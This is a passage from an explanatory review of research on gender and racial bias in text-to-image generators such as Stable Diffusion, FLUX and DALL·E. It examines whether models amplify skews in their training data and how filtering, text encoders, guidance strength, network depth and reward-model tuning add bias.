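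The researchers also compared the people in the images with estimates from GPT-4o, a language model, of who would plausibly have done each activity. FLUX.1 showed too many men by this standard, even for cooking. For work, GPT-4o's estimates were about equal for men and women by the 21st century, but FLUX.1 still showed more men. For education in the 17th and 18th centuries, FLUX.1 showed mostly women, although the estimates were mostly men. FLUX.1 seems to connect certain activities with one gender regardless of the date. A generator that simply repeated the past should have got the historical scenes roughly right. However, GPT-4o is a rough standard, because the team could check its estimates against real statistics for only three types of activity, and by continent rather than race.

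### Newer generators are not always fairer

If old data were the main problem, newer generators should do better. Vice and colleagues tested 103 models that appeared between August 2022 and December 2024. General-purpose models improved slightly over that period, while models for art and anime got worse. However, the study measured bias for objects in general, not for social groups. Each model made three images for each of 100 random objects. If the prompt asked for an apple and the image also showed a tree, the tree counted towards bias. The overall score was:

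B = −[ ln(D) + ln(1 − H) + ln(1 − M) ]

D describes how evenly unrequested objects are spread across the images, H measures the mismatch between the objects in the prompt and those in the image, and M is the share of images in which a classifier failed to recognise the requested object. A lower B means less bias. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored −1.64, version 2.1 scored −1.69 and version 3.5 Large scored −1.77. Stable Diffusion XL, released between versions 2.1 and 3.5, had the worst score, −1.45. A generator with a very low B could still show gender bias, for example by depicting every engineer as a man.

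Gupta and Brown found a similar setback for gender. In the occupations they tallied, Stable Diffusion XL was more skewed than both the older version 1.5 and the newer version 3 Medium. Women's share of the images averaged 20 to 46 percentage points below their share of the US workforce, depending on the version.

Other tests suggest that gender balance and racial diversity don't improve together. *BiasIG* (2026) reports that recent models produce fairly balanced numbers of men and women but still do poorly on racial diversity. The gender finding doesn't necessarily conflict with Gupta and Brown's results, because an overall balance can hide large differences between jobs. In *BAFIS* (2026), FLUX.1-dev produced nearly equal numbers of men and women, but every model strongly favoured light skin. The racial skew was larger for German prompts than for English ones. Each model's training data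 was the same for both sets of prompts, so the overall age of that data cannot explain the difference.

Comparing older and newer versions of an image generator doesn't isolate the effect of the training data's age. A new version usually also differs in size, design, text encoder and captions, and its developers may have worked on fairness. Whether the new version is more or less biased than the old one, the comparison therefore can't show whether newer pictures helped.

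### Generated pictures in later training data

New training data may also contain the output of older generators. People post generated pictures online, where crawlers collect them, and some companies add them to their training data on purpose. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure*, revised in June 2026, lists synthetic data and usage data among the sources for its FLUX models. A new generated picture can carry associations its generator learned from much older material.

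In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested whether this increases bias by replacing 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and then all of the images in two datasets with images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the original captions. They trained CLIP-type models on the larger dataset, which has about 2.8 million image-caption pairs, and captioning models on the other.

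One test measured how well the CLIP-type models found the right picture for a caption, depending on who was in it. As the share of generated pictures in the training data rose, the gap in accuracy widened between age groups, narrowed between men and women, and stayed the same between people with lighter and darker skin. About half of the bias tests on these models showed no clear trend. A measure of skin-tone bias rose from 1.1 to 3.1 for one of the two captioning models when all the training pictures were generated, but returned to its starting value of 2.2 for the other.

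Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the original pictures were already very skewed, so replacing them with skewed generated images may have changed little. In a labelled part of the larger collection, 3,166 pictures showed people with lighter skin and 318 showed people with darker skin. Second, Stable Diffusion 1.5 often blurred faces, which may have kept the models from learning much about gender or age. Better generators don't have that flaw, so the apparent benefit could disappear when they are used. The experiment may also understate the problem because original captions tend to be more detailed than the prompts people type. Chen and colleagues did not train any new image generators.

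In *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a generator and a classifier over repeated rounds on a growing pool of images that included generated ones. Their hundreds of experiments used coloured digits and pictures of objects, so they provide little evidence about how generators depict people.

Machine-written captions can also bring old ideas into recent training data. *‘We can see a savage’* (Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,800 captions that Midjourney wrote for photographs of "human zoos", 19th- and 20th-century exhibitions of colonised people. The researchers judged that 54.5% of the captions flattened or ignored the people's culture, and that 11.1% described the people as animals or objects. The photographs were made from a colonial point of view, so they are an extreme test, and the study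 did not look at generated images. But if a developer used such captions for training, a new generator would learn from colonial descriptions written in the 2020s.

### Varying only the date

To measure the effect of age directly, researchers would need to train the same generator twice, on images that differ only in date. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for social bias in image generators. In the closest technical work, Garg and colleagues trained CLIP models on data from successive years, but they tested accuracy rather than bias, and CLIP does not generate images.

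The closest work on bias concerns text. Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data*, examined language models trained on social media posts up to successive dates. Most types of social bias stayed about the same from one model to the next, and the posts themselves consistently favoured men over women. These findings may not apply to images, and they cover only a short period, while changes in who does a job can take decades.

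Garg and colleagues' collection of timestamped image-text pairs could support the missing experiment, a comparison of generators trained on older and newer images. After basic filtering, the collection contains about 637 million pairs from 2014 to 2017 and 1.28 billion from 2020 to 2022, more in each period than all of LAION-400M. A team could train one generator on an equal number of pairs from each period, keep the text encoder, caption method and training procedure the same, and count who appears in the images generated for each job. The team would also need to find out when the pictures were taken, because the timestamps record only when they appeared online, and old photographs posted recently would blur the comparison.

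## Whether a model exaggerates the bias in its data

Nobody has isolated the effect of the training pictures' age, but several teams have compared Stable Diffusion's output with those pictures to test whether the model exaggerates their skew. Exaggeration would be surprising, because training rewards a network for matching the captioned pictures, and a network that leaned further towards male engineers than the pictures do would make larger errors. If the generated images are more skewed, either something besides this matching affects them or the comparison uses the wrong training pictures.

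### A formula for amplification

Seshadri and colleagues, who published the final version of their study in 2024, measure amplification for each job with a formula from earlier research on image-labelling models:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images, and T is the percentage of women in the training images. Each term is a distance from an even split, so A is how many percentage points more lopsided the generated images are than the training images. A negative A means the generated images are less lopsided. The formula measures from 50% whether or not an even split is the right goal.

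In the engineer example described earlier, women make up 10% of the generated images, which is 40 points from an even split. They make up 25% of all the matching training pictures, which is 25 points from an even split, so the amplification is 15 points. The training pictures whose captions don't state a gender are also 40 points from an even split, so measured against those, the amplification is zero.

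The 25% figure implies that about half the captions state a gender (½ × 40 + ½ × 10 = 25). The two kinds of caption differ because people tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. Seshadri and colleagues found that captions explicitly stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones.

The round numbers come from the study's opening example, and its detailed results for engineers don't fit them as neatly. Women were 20.6% of the engineers in the training sample, but 0% to 2.6% of those generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0% to 10.6% of those generated by version 1.5, depending on the prompt. Only one of the eight combinations of prompt and version reached 10%. If 10% is the right baseline, the other seven amplified the skew by 7 to 10 points. The example explains the caption problem well, but it doesn't prove that amplification disappears once the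 captions match.

### Matching the captions to the prompts

The full study covered 62 occupations. For each one, the researchers gave Stable Diffusion four prompts, which asked for a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling and a photo of the person at work. They generated 500 images per prompt, or 124,000 for each version of the model. To sample the training data, they searched the English part of LAION-5B for captions that named the job and took a random 500. They kept only pictures with a single face, used CLIP to label perceived gender, and dropped pictures where CLIP's confidence was below 90%. When seven people labelled 200 of the pictures, CLIP's label matched the majority's on 98%.

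When the researchers used all captions that named the job, version 1.4 appeared to amplify the skew by an average of 12.57 points. They then narrowed the captions in two ways. They first removed those with gendered words, pronouns or first names, because 59.5% of captions contained such clues and the prompts contained none.

Second, they used a language model to find the 500 captions for each job that were closest in meaning to the prompt. This helps when a word has several meanings. Captions with "president" often referred to the head of a charity, a business association or a basketball team's operations, while the generator mostly drew national leaders. The closest captions were like "Official Portrait of President Ronald Reagan".

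| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification, version 1.4 | Average amplification, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All that name the job | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| Those without gender clues | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Those closest to the prompt, without gender clues | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Narrowing the captions removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The researchers then used the original training captions as prompts and generated ten images for each. Average amplification in version 1.4 fell to 0.68 points.

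That last figure is low partly because most of the captions state a gender and the generator followed them 98.4% of the time, so the images could not differ much from the pictures. Captions without gender clues are a better test, and the average for those was 2.05 points. Both figures are small but statistically distinguishable from zero. Seshadri and colleagues call this a lower bound, because few people type prompts that look like web captions.

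Matching the captions arguably changes the question, since someone who types "a photo of a mechanic" still gets fewer women than the training pictures of mechanics contain. But the cause of that gap affects what a developer should do. If a network exaggerates everything it learns, the developer needs to change the network or how it runs. If the skew comes from the mismatch between short prompts and detailed captions, different captions could help, and the researchers suggest rewriting them to resemble what people type.

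### What the matching leaves unexplained

The remaining 4.35 points are an average over four very different results. After both corrections, amplification was 1.11 points for the prompt about a face, 3.06 for the smiling person, 4.05 for the person at work and 8.72 for the portrait. Only the last two were statistically distinguishable from zero. The word "portrait" may steer the generator towards official or historical pictures, which more often show men, but the study did not test this.

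The uncorrected shares also depended heavily on the prompt. Women were 29% of the attorneys in the training sample, but in images from version 1.4 they were 9% of attorneys in portraits and 65% of attorneys at work. A generator therefore has no single level of bias for a job, and an audit that uses only one prompt could find either strong amplification or a shift in the opposite direction.

The averages also leave out some of the biggest changes. The formula doesn't work for jobs that cross the midpoint, since a move from 40% women to 60% would score zero, so the researchers excluded jobs that leaned toward one gender in the training pictures and the other in the generated images. Five jobs switched like this for every prompt in both versions: assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor.

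| Occupation | Women in training pictures | Women in images from version 1.4, across the four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 65% | 5–18% |
| Dentist | 59% | 4–42% |
| Painter | 53% | 4–36% |
| Assistant | 45% | 56–76% |
| Author | 43% | 53–84% |

Some other jobs crossed the 50% mark for only some prompts. Women were 30% of the surgeons in the training pictures but 83% of those generated for the prompt about a face. This shift goes against the stereotype that surgeons are men. Seshadri and colleagues had no explanation for the switches. Their average measures how much further the remaining jobs leaned in their original direction, so a low value does not mean that the generator copied its data closely.

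The generated images also reflect the pictures and captions OpenAI used to train CLIP, the text encoder. OpenAI has never released that training data, so outsiders can examine only the LAION data. If CLIP associates "engineer" with men more strongly than LAION does, the images could be more skewed than LAION even if the image network did not exaggerate any bias. The study can't separate this effect from amplification by the network.

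### Different pictures, mixed results

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, made a similar comparison for 150 occupations. They compared 1.83 million pictures from LAION-5B with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The generator amplified the gender skew for 56% of the occupations, reproduced it for 22% and reduced it for 22%.

Amplification was the most common result, and the typical occupation was more skewed in the generated images than in the training data. But results varied by occupation, and designers were less skewed in the generated images. Teachers were close to evenly split in the training data but not in the generated images. The skew for aides shrank but changed direction. Friedrich and colleagues saw no clear tendency for individual jobs and thought it difficult to attribute the differences to any one part of the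 system.

They also chose their training pictures differently, by searching for pictures that resembled the prompt instead of captions that named the job, according to Seshadri and colleagues. This avoids some problems with captions, such as business presidents turning up in a search for heads of state, but it still allows pictures whose captions state a gender. The search may also favour pictures that fit a stereotype, which would make the training data look more skewed and the amplification look smaller. The two studies therefore aren't independent measurements of the same quantity, though both found more amplification than reduction.

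Later summaries leave out much of this nuance. The 2026 survey by Smith and colleagues presents the engineer example as plain amplification. It also cites Seshadri and colleagues for the claim that biases in generators result largely from amplification, although their study found that most of the apparent amplification came from how the comparison was made.

According to the survey, the image network exaggerates skews to reduce its training error, but a network reduces that error by matching the data. The survey cites two studies as evidence of the network's role. The less relevant one is the experiment by Chen and colleagues with generated training pictures, which did not test whether a generator exaggerates skews in its own training data.

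### Generators that never see a caption

Two teams trained generators on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities' faces with labels for gender and other features. The generators learned from the pictures alone and produced random faces without a prompt, so captions couldn't distort the comparison.

*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that clear-cut features were about as common in generated faces as in real ones. The researchers generated 10,000 faces and used the same classifier on the generated and real pictures, so that its errors would affect both. For features such as "male", "eyeglasses" and "bald", the shares in the two sets differed by an average of 0.71 percentage points. For features that come in degrees, such as "young" and "smiling", the average difference was at least 3.25 points.

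The larger differences don't necessarily mean that the generator handles those features worse. Many faces are neither clearly young nor clearly old, so a slight change in appearance can move many of them across the classifier's dividing line. Few faces are near the line for eyeglasses. The averages also leave out the direction of each difference, so they show how much the generator's output differs from its data, but not whether the generator made existing skews worse.

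Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, found amplification on CelebA. They trained networks of increasing depth, measured by the number of processing blocks that compress a picture into more abstract features. Men made up 41.68% of the training pictures.

| Processing blocks | Men in generated faces | Amplification, by the formula above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.33% | 1.35 points |
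| 3 | 39.18% | 2.50 |
| 4 | 37.22% | 4.46 |
| 5 | 30.36% | 11.32 |
| 6 | 28.85% | 12.83 |

A larger network with only two blocks produced 40.85% men, which suggests that depth matters more than the number of weights. Hakemi and colleagues compare the effect to a vote among neighbours. In their account, a shallow network produces a face that resembles a few training pictures, while a deeper one blends many of them, so the majority tends to win the vote. Since most of the faces in CelebA are women's, the deeper networks produced even more women. This kind of amplification favours whichever group is larger in the data, even when that goes against the usual pattern of too many men.

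The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues varied the width of the layers, not the number of blocks. Their larger network stayed closer to the data than their smaller one. Together, the results suggest that some generator designs can reproduce a gender ratio almost exactly, but others don't. Neither study shows how much of Stable Diffusion's remaining amplification comes from its depth, because Stable Diffusion has a different design and far more varied training pictures.

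### The same model with different settings

Even a network that has learned its data perfectly can produce more skewed images, because the software that runs it doesn't simply draw from what it learned. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the network's estimates with and without the prompt. In an idealised version, it changes the probability of an image x for a prompt y to:

p(x | y)^(1 + w) ÷ p(x)^w

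The result is then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here w is the guidance strength, and w = 0 leaves the learned proportions unchanged. Suppose the network has learned that 10% of engineers and 45% of all people are women. With w = 1, the relative weight for women is 0.10² ÷ 0.45, or 0.022, and the weight for men is 0.90² ÷ 0.55, or 1.473. Women's share of the generated engineers drops from 10% to about 1.5%. Real software only approximates this formula, so the example shows the direction of the effect rather than its likely size.

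In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) tested how guidance strength and the number of noise-removal steps affect bias in generators whose training data they controlled. In one dataset of faces, nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. Another dataset linked handwritten digits to background colours. The same trained generator produced images that were less skewed than the data with weak guidance and few noise-removal steps, but more skewed than the data with strong guidance.

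The team also generated portraits of lawyers with Stable Diffusion 2.1. As the number of steps increased from 6 to 250, the share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3%. A score for image quality stopped improving early on, but the share of women kept falling. Roos and colleagues did not call this amplification of LAION's bias, because they had not estimated the share of women in comparable training pictures. They considered such an estimate too complex, given the mismatch between captions and prompts.

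Their result weakens any claim that a model "amplifies bias" if the claim doesn't specify how the model was run. It also raises the question of which output best represents what the network learned. The team suggests that output generated with a very large number of steps comes closest, since using fewer steps introduces more numerical error. If so, images generated with few steps are less skewed partly because of that error.

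### How well the data predict the images

Girrbach and colleagues used their labels for LAION-400M to study gender bias across a much wider range of words. They took thousands of social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each category, they found the pictures that showed only women or only men, and calculated what share of these showed women. They then generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 from the prompt "A picture of a {category}", aiming for 100 usable images each, and calculated the same share.

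The two shares had a correlation of 0.80 for both versions. A straight line based on the training data predicted 64% of the variation between categories in the images for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4 (R² = 0.64 and 0.63). The abstract states that the data predict 60–70% of gender bias in Stable Diffusion and CLIP.

R² measures how well the data predict which categories have more women than others. A generator can preserve that order perfectly while making every skew worse, so this result does not mean that the data cause about two thirds of the bias and the generator adds the rest. The invented example below has three categories and three generators.

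| | Women, category 1 | Women, category 2 | Women, category 3 | R² | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 30% | 50% | 70% | | |
| Generator that copies the data | 30% | 50% | 70% | 1 | 0 points |
| Generator that doubles each distance from 50% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 1 | 13.3 |
| Generator that shows 20 points fewer women | 10% | 30% | 50% | 1 | 6.7 |

All three have a perfect R², but only the first reproduces the data. Telling them apart requires the slope and position of the line as well as how closely the points follow it. The results from Seshadri and colleagues include cases of the second pattern. With the prompt about a face, the share of women among programmers fell from 23% in the training pictures to 0.2% in the generated images. It rose from 79% to 97% for hairdressers and from 89% to 100% for nurses. The occupations stayed in the same order, but the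 differences between them grew. The training figures include pictures whose captions state a gender, so part of the growth comes from the mismatch between captions and prompts.

The same mismatch affects the LAION-400M comparison, because Girrbach and colleagues kept captions with gender words. If such captions pull the share of women towards the middle in a regular way, they would change the slope of the line but barely reduce R². A high R² therefore can't show whether the mismatch matters.

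The unpredicted 36% doesn't measure what the generator adds, either. With 100 images per category, chance alone can easily move a share by 5 points, and labelling errors and words with several meanings add more scatter. LAION-400M is also only a stand-in for the training data, since Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B. Some of the rest may come from the data in ways that a simple count misses, for example if a category often appears alongside another word tied to one gender. The researchers list such indirect effects and amplification as possible explanations for the remainder. But amplification that followed a regular pattern would be counted in the predictable 64%.

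A correlation of 0.80 across so many categories still suggests that the training data influences the generated images, which gives developers a reason to examine the training pictures before they train a model. It does not fully establish the cause, because CLIP learned from other web data that probably contains many of the same associations.

### Race and newer generators

No published study appears to have repeated the matched comparison for race. Girrbach and colleagues tried to relate racial skew in LAION-400M to the generators' output, but the results were inconclusive because too few pictures of people who weren't White appeared with each category. Across the four versions of Stable Diffusion that Gupta and Brown tested, software labelled 59% of the people in the images as White. White people's share of the LAION-400M boxes that received a racial label was similar, at more than half.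 This similarity is weak evidence against amplification, because the studies used different classifiers and Gupta and Brown's figure covers 20 jobs, while the LAION-400M figure covers people of every kind.

Other studies use different baselines. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025) examines generated images of people with 93 stigmatised identities, including illnesses, disabilities and religions. Stable Diffusion XL gave these people darker and less varied skin tones than two earlier versions did. The study also compares the images with three collections of face photographs. Skin tones in Stable Diffusion XL's images were between 36% more varied and 56% less varied than in the photographs, depending on the collection and the measure. None of these collections is LAION, so the "amplification" in the title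 refers to a change between versions and a difference from other photographs.

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) covers the newer systems Flux Schnell, Imagen-4 Fast and a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. It compares their images with US census data for prompts based on occupations, surnames and places. Flux Schnell came closest to the census, with an average distance of 0.310 on a scale from 0 to 1, just ahead of Imagen-4 Fast at 0.312. A distance of 0.31 means about 31% of the images would have to show a different racial group to match the census. Because these gaps are measured against the census, they could come entirely from the training pictures.

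The comparison may become harder even if companies release their data. Machine-written captions of about 100 words probably mention a person's apparent gender most of the time, which would leave few captions without gender to compare with a short prompt. And if a separate language model expands the prompt before the generator runs, that model may add a gender, so a skewed result could be weak evidence of what the image network learned.

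### What "amplification" can mean

A claim of amplification has to specify the generator and its settings, the prompts, the attribute and a comparable set of training pictures. For gender and occupation in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, the evidence supports fairly modest amplification. Short prompts produced images with a gender imbalance about 12 points larger than in training pictures whose captions named the same jobs, but only about 4 points larger than in those with the most similar captions. The smaller figure is the better estimate of what the generator itself adds, although it includes any influence from CLIP, depends on the prompt and excludes jobs where the imbalance reversed direction.

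For race, and for current commercial generators, the evidence supports claims that the images are skewed and differ from population figures, but not yet that the models amplify the bias in their data. It is also unclear how the early Stable Diffusion versions added those few points. The comparison treats everything between the training pictures and the finished image as a single step, but developers filter the pictures, choose a text encoder and tune the model, and each of these choices can change who appears.

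## How filters, text encoders and tuning add bias

The best evidence that filtering, the text encoder or later tuning adds bias comes from experiments that change only that step.

### Filtering the training pictures

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, released in 2022, on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. It first removed violent and sexual pictures so that the generator would not produce similar ones. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how this filtering made a model more biased.

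OpenAI trained classifiers to recognise the unwanted pictures and set them to miss as few as possible, accepting many false alarms. The classifiers removed about 5% of the collection, and most of those pictures did not break the company's rules. To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with identical settings, one on all the pictures and the other on the filtered ones. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, while the filtered version produced almost only men. Only the filtering differed, so this is good evidence that it caused the change, although OpenAI gave no counts of the images.

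OpenAI suggested two explanations. The web may show women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers may have been biased. Staff then compared how often certain words appeared in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. A shift that small doesn't explain why nearly all the generated CEOs were men. The filter may have removed an especially large share of the pictures of businesswomen, or a later step may have magnified the shift. OpenAI did not report testing either possibility.

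The company corrected the problem by reweighting, which makes some of the remaining pictures count more in training. In its example, a filter removes 75% of the dog photos and 50% of the cat photos from a set that had equal numbers of each, leaving two cat photos for every dog photo. Doubling the weight of each dog photo restores the balance.

For the real collection, OpenAI did not have to choose categories by hand. It trained another classifier on samples from the filtered and unfiltered collections to estimate which one a picture came from. Each picture's weight was:

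weight = P(unfiltered | picture) ÷ P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered collection, the picture's weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. OpenAI chose a weak classifier so that it would detect broad kinds of picture that filtering had made rarer, rather than relearn the filter's exact rule.

OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, and it then behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the problem prompts. The weighted frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. Reweighting largely undid the filter's effect on these words, but it didn't remove the original bias, since the unfiltered model already favoured male CEOs. It also gives more weight only to the pictures of women that remain, and can't restore the pictures the filter removed.

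OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the collection, but gave no word counts for that step. For DALL·E 3, it relaxed the broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic sexual and hateful images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) credits this change with reducing the bias against images of women but gives no figures. In an early trial, the people in DALL·E 3's images tended to be White, young and female, so not every generator shows too few women overall.

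A filter on finished images can add bias too. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 36 of 4,614 generated images. It concludes that the checker was sensitive to the presence of women, though 36 images is a small number to base that on.

### What the text encoder passes on

Prompts that the text encoder turns into similar numbers tend to produce similar images. Friedrich and colleagues tested whether CLIP links gender with certain kinds of work by comparing its numbers for pictures of men and women with its numbers for pictures related to different fields. Pictures of men were closer to science and pictures of women to the arts, with an effect size of 0.63 standard deviations. The effects were similar for engineering versus caregiving (0.57) and career versus family (0.58).

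This test used CLIP's image encoder, whereas Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder. CLIP learned to match images with text, so the text encoder probably has similar associations, but the test doesn't show that those associations affect the generated images.

Smith and colleagues argue that if an encoder associates "doctor" mainly with men, this restricts the image before generation begins. This claim is probably too strong for common words. The image network learns from its own training pictures what to draw for the encoder's numbers. If half its pictures of doctors showed women, it could learn to draw women half the time, even if an encoder such as CLIP placed "doctor" closer to "man". The encoder's associations probably matter more for unusual prompts, where the network has few examples and must rely on captions with similar numbers.

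A direct test would train two generators that differ only in their encoders. Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024), in *Generated Bias*, instead tried to separate the stages of two finished generators, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2. They used CLIP to score prompts and generated images:

score = average similarity to male examples − average similarity to female examples

Mandal and colleagues then took the absolute values of the image and text scores and treated the difference between them as the bias that the later stages introduced. For nurses, the difference was 0.06 in both generators. For doctors, it was 0.00 in DALL·E 2 and 0.01 in Stable Diffusion 2. They conclude that the diffusion process itself contributes to bias.

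Their method has two weaknesses. Because it ignores signs, the 0.06 could mean that the later stages reduced the bias. CLIP's similarities between two texts also may not be on the same scale as its similarities between two images, so a difference could appear even if the generator added nothing. The researchers' second measure, a ratio, is less stable because it divides by the text score and becomes very large when the text is nearly neutral. In Stable Diffusion 2, the ratio was 26 for gymnastics and 2.9 for a make-up kit, although the make-up kit had twice as much bias by the first measure.

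Words can also affect parts of an image that they don't describe. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) reports that gender words in a prompt change the objects in the image as well as the people. OpenAI gave DALL·E 3 a prompt about a woman playing the violin next to an Asian man with a guitar, and the violinist tended to look Asian too. When the prompt described the guitarist as African, the violinist did not change in the same way.

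These associations persist in newer models. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) had four image generators depict people from 92 occupations in settings related and unrelated to their work. In three of the generators, including Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5, every dancer was labelled female in every type of setting. The encoder, the image network or both could be responsible.

### How guidance narrows the choice

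Guidance is easier to test because the software can change its strength without retraining anything. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the standard formula:

ε̃ = ε(∅) + w × [ε(c) − ε(∅)]

Here ε(c) and ε(∅) are the network's noise estimates with the prompt and with an empty one, and w is the guidance setting. In this version, w = 1 means no exaggeration, and the idealised formula given earlier becomes:

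p(x) × p(c | x)^w

The first factor is how common the image is in general, and the second is the probability that its description is that prompt, raised to the power w.

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of three kinds of picture: men in hard hats, men without them and women without them. Suppose also that the pictures with hard hats are twice as likely to have the caption "engineer". The generated engineers would then be:

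| Guidance setting | Men in hard hats | Men without hard hats | Women without hard hats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 88.9% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 7 | 98.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Women almost disappear, even though they fit the prompt just as well as the men without hard hats. Guidance favours the most typical engineers, and in this collection those are all men.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured the effect in real generators. They separated a generator's distance from a chosen target into two parts:

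total bias = (share at the current setting − share at a reference setting) + (share at the reference setting − target)

A generator's bias can be divided into model bias, which is present without guidance, and guidance bias, which guidance adds. For example, if the target is 50% women, and a generator produces 30% without guidance and 15% with it, the model accounts for 20 of the 35 missing percentage points and guidance for 15.

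The team generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance settings. In FLUX.2, a recent model from Black Forest Labs, the share of women varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points across settings from 1 to 5. At the worst setting for each occupation, the images were on average 44.3 points from an even split, or roughly 94 people of one gender for every 6 of the other. Most of this bias arose at low settings, so small changes around the default of 4 would have a smaller effect. For race, which the team tested only in Stable Diffusion 3, the range was 20.2 points.

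Guidance also affected men and women differently. Among combinations of occupation and prompt with US workforce figures, stronger guidance in FLUX.2 increased the majority gender's share in 96.2% of those for mostly male jobs, but in only 39.6% of those for mostly female jobs.

Kim and colleagues trace this to the empty prompt, which produces more women than men. Guidance pushes images away from what the empty prompt would produce, and therefore towards men. As a result, the tipping point in FLUX.2 was about 63% women rather than 50%, so an occupation with 55% women at low guidance would tend to lose women as guidance increased. When the team shifted the empty prompt towards men, the tipping point moved to 50%, as their explanation predicts. This is strong evidence that guidance causes part of the skew towards men.

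Guidance may also explain some of the roughly 4 points of amplification that Seshadri and colleagues still found after matching the captions, because they tested Stable Diffusion at a single guidance setting. However, Roos and colleagues conclude that changing settings such as guidance can reduce a bias but not eliminate it.

### Depth and compression

Hakemi and colleagues found the same effect of depth with handwritten digits as with celebrity faces. They trained networks on sixes and nines in unequal proportions, such as 90% to 10%. The shallowest network roughly reproduced these proportions, while deeper ones produced fewer of the rarer digit.

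A numerical example illustrates their comparison with a vote among neighbours. If 40% of the training faces are men and each new face takes the majority gender of three randomly chosen training faces, about 35% of the new faces will be men. With nine chosen faces instead of three, the share falls to about 27%.

Deeper networks also produced more varied images, by a standard measure of visual difference. Strong guidance usually reduces variety, so a developer who checks how varied the images are might notice the side effects of guidance but could miss the effect of depth. These networks were small and took no prompts, so the size of the effect in a commercial generator is unknown.

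Smith and colleagues suggest that bias can also enter when the encoder compresses pictures into small grids. They argue that compression keeps the features most common in the training data and may lose details of certain skin tones, facial features or cultural objects. This is plausible, but they present no measurements. Researchers could test it by compressing and restoring photographs of different groups, then comparing the errors.

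### Tuning to a preference score

After the main training, many developers tune a generator to produce images that another model, called a reward model, scores highly. Reward models often learn from people's choices between generated images. PickScore, for example, learned from the choices of anonymous users of a web app. A high score is supposed to mean that an image looks good and matches its prompt, but it can also reflect which people the raters preferred to see in images.

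Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, examined several widely used reward models. They used three fast generators that produce an image in a single step. Without changing the generators' weights, they repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the score:

best noise = the noise ε that maximises R(G(ε, p), p)

G is the generator, p is the prompt, and R is the reward model. The actual procedure also included a term limiting how far the noise could change.

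The first test used prompts that stated the person's race and gender, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". Raising the images' PickScore ratings increased the share that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The process removed clothing from some of the women, although the prompts did not specify this.

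The second test used prompts that mentioned neither race nor gender. The researchers searched for starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted that noise to raise the score and checked whether the person's apparent race had changed.

| Reward model | People not labelled White at first who were labelled White afterwards |
|---|---|
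| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

People who already looked White nearly always still did after the team raised the score. When the team lowered the score instead, people who weren't White were more likely to keep their apparent race. This suggests that the scores influenced the change. If the search had merely found unusual starting noise, any change to that noise would have brought back the generator's usual White doctor, whether the score went up or down. The exact percentages are less certain, because the team used CLIP to label race and HPS is an adapted version of CLIP.

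The researchers also scored existing sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest", so a high score did not simply reflect a flattering association. For occupations, the scores tended to follow US employment figures, rating men higher in mostly male jobs and women higher in mostly female ones. The exceptions all favored men, who also scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female jobs.

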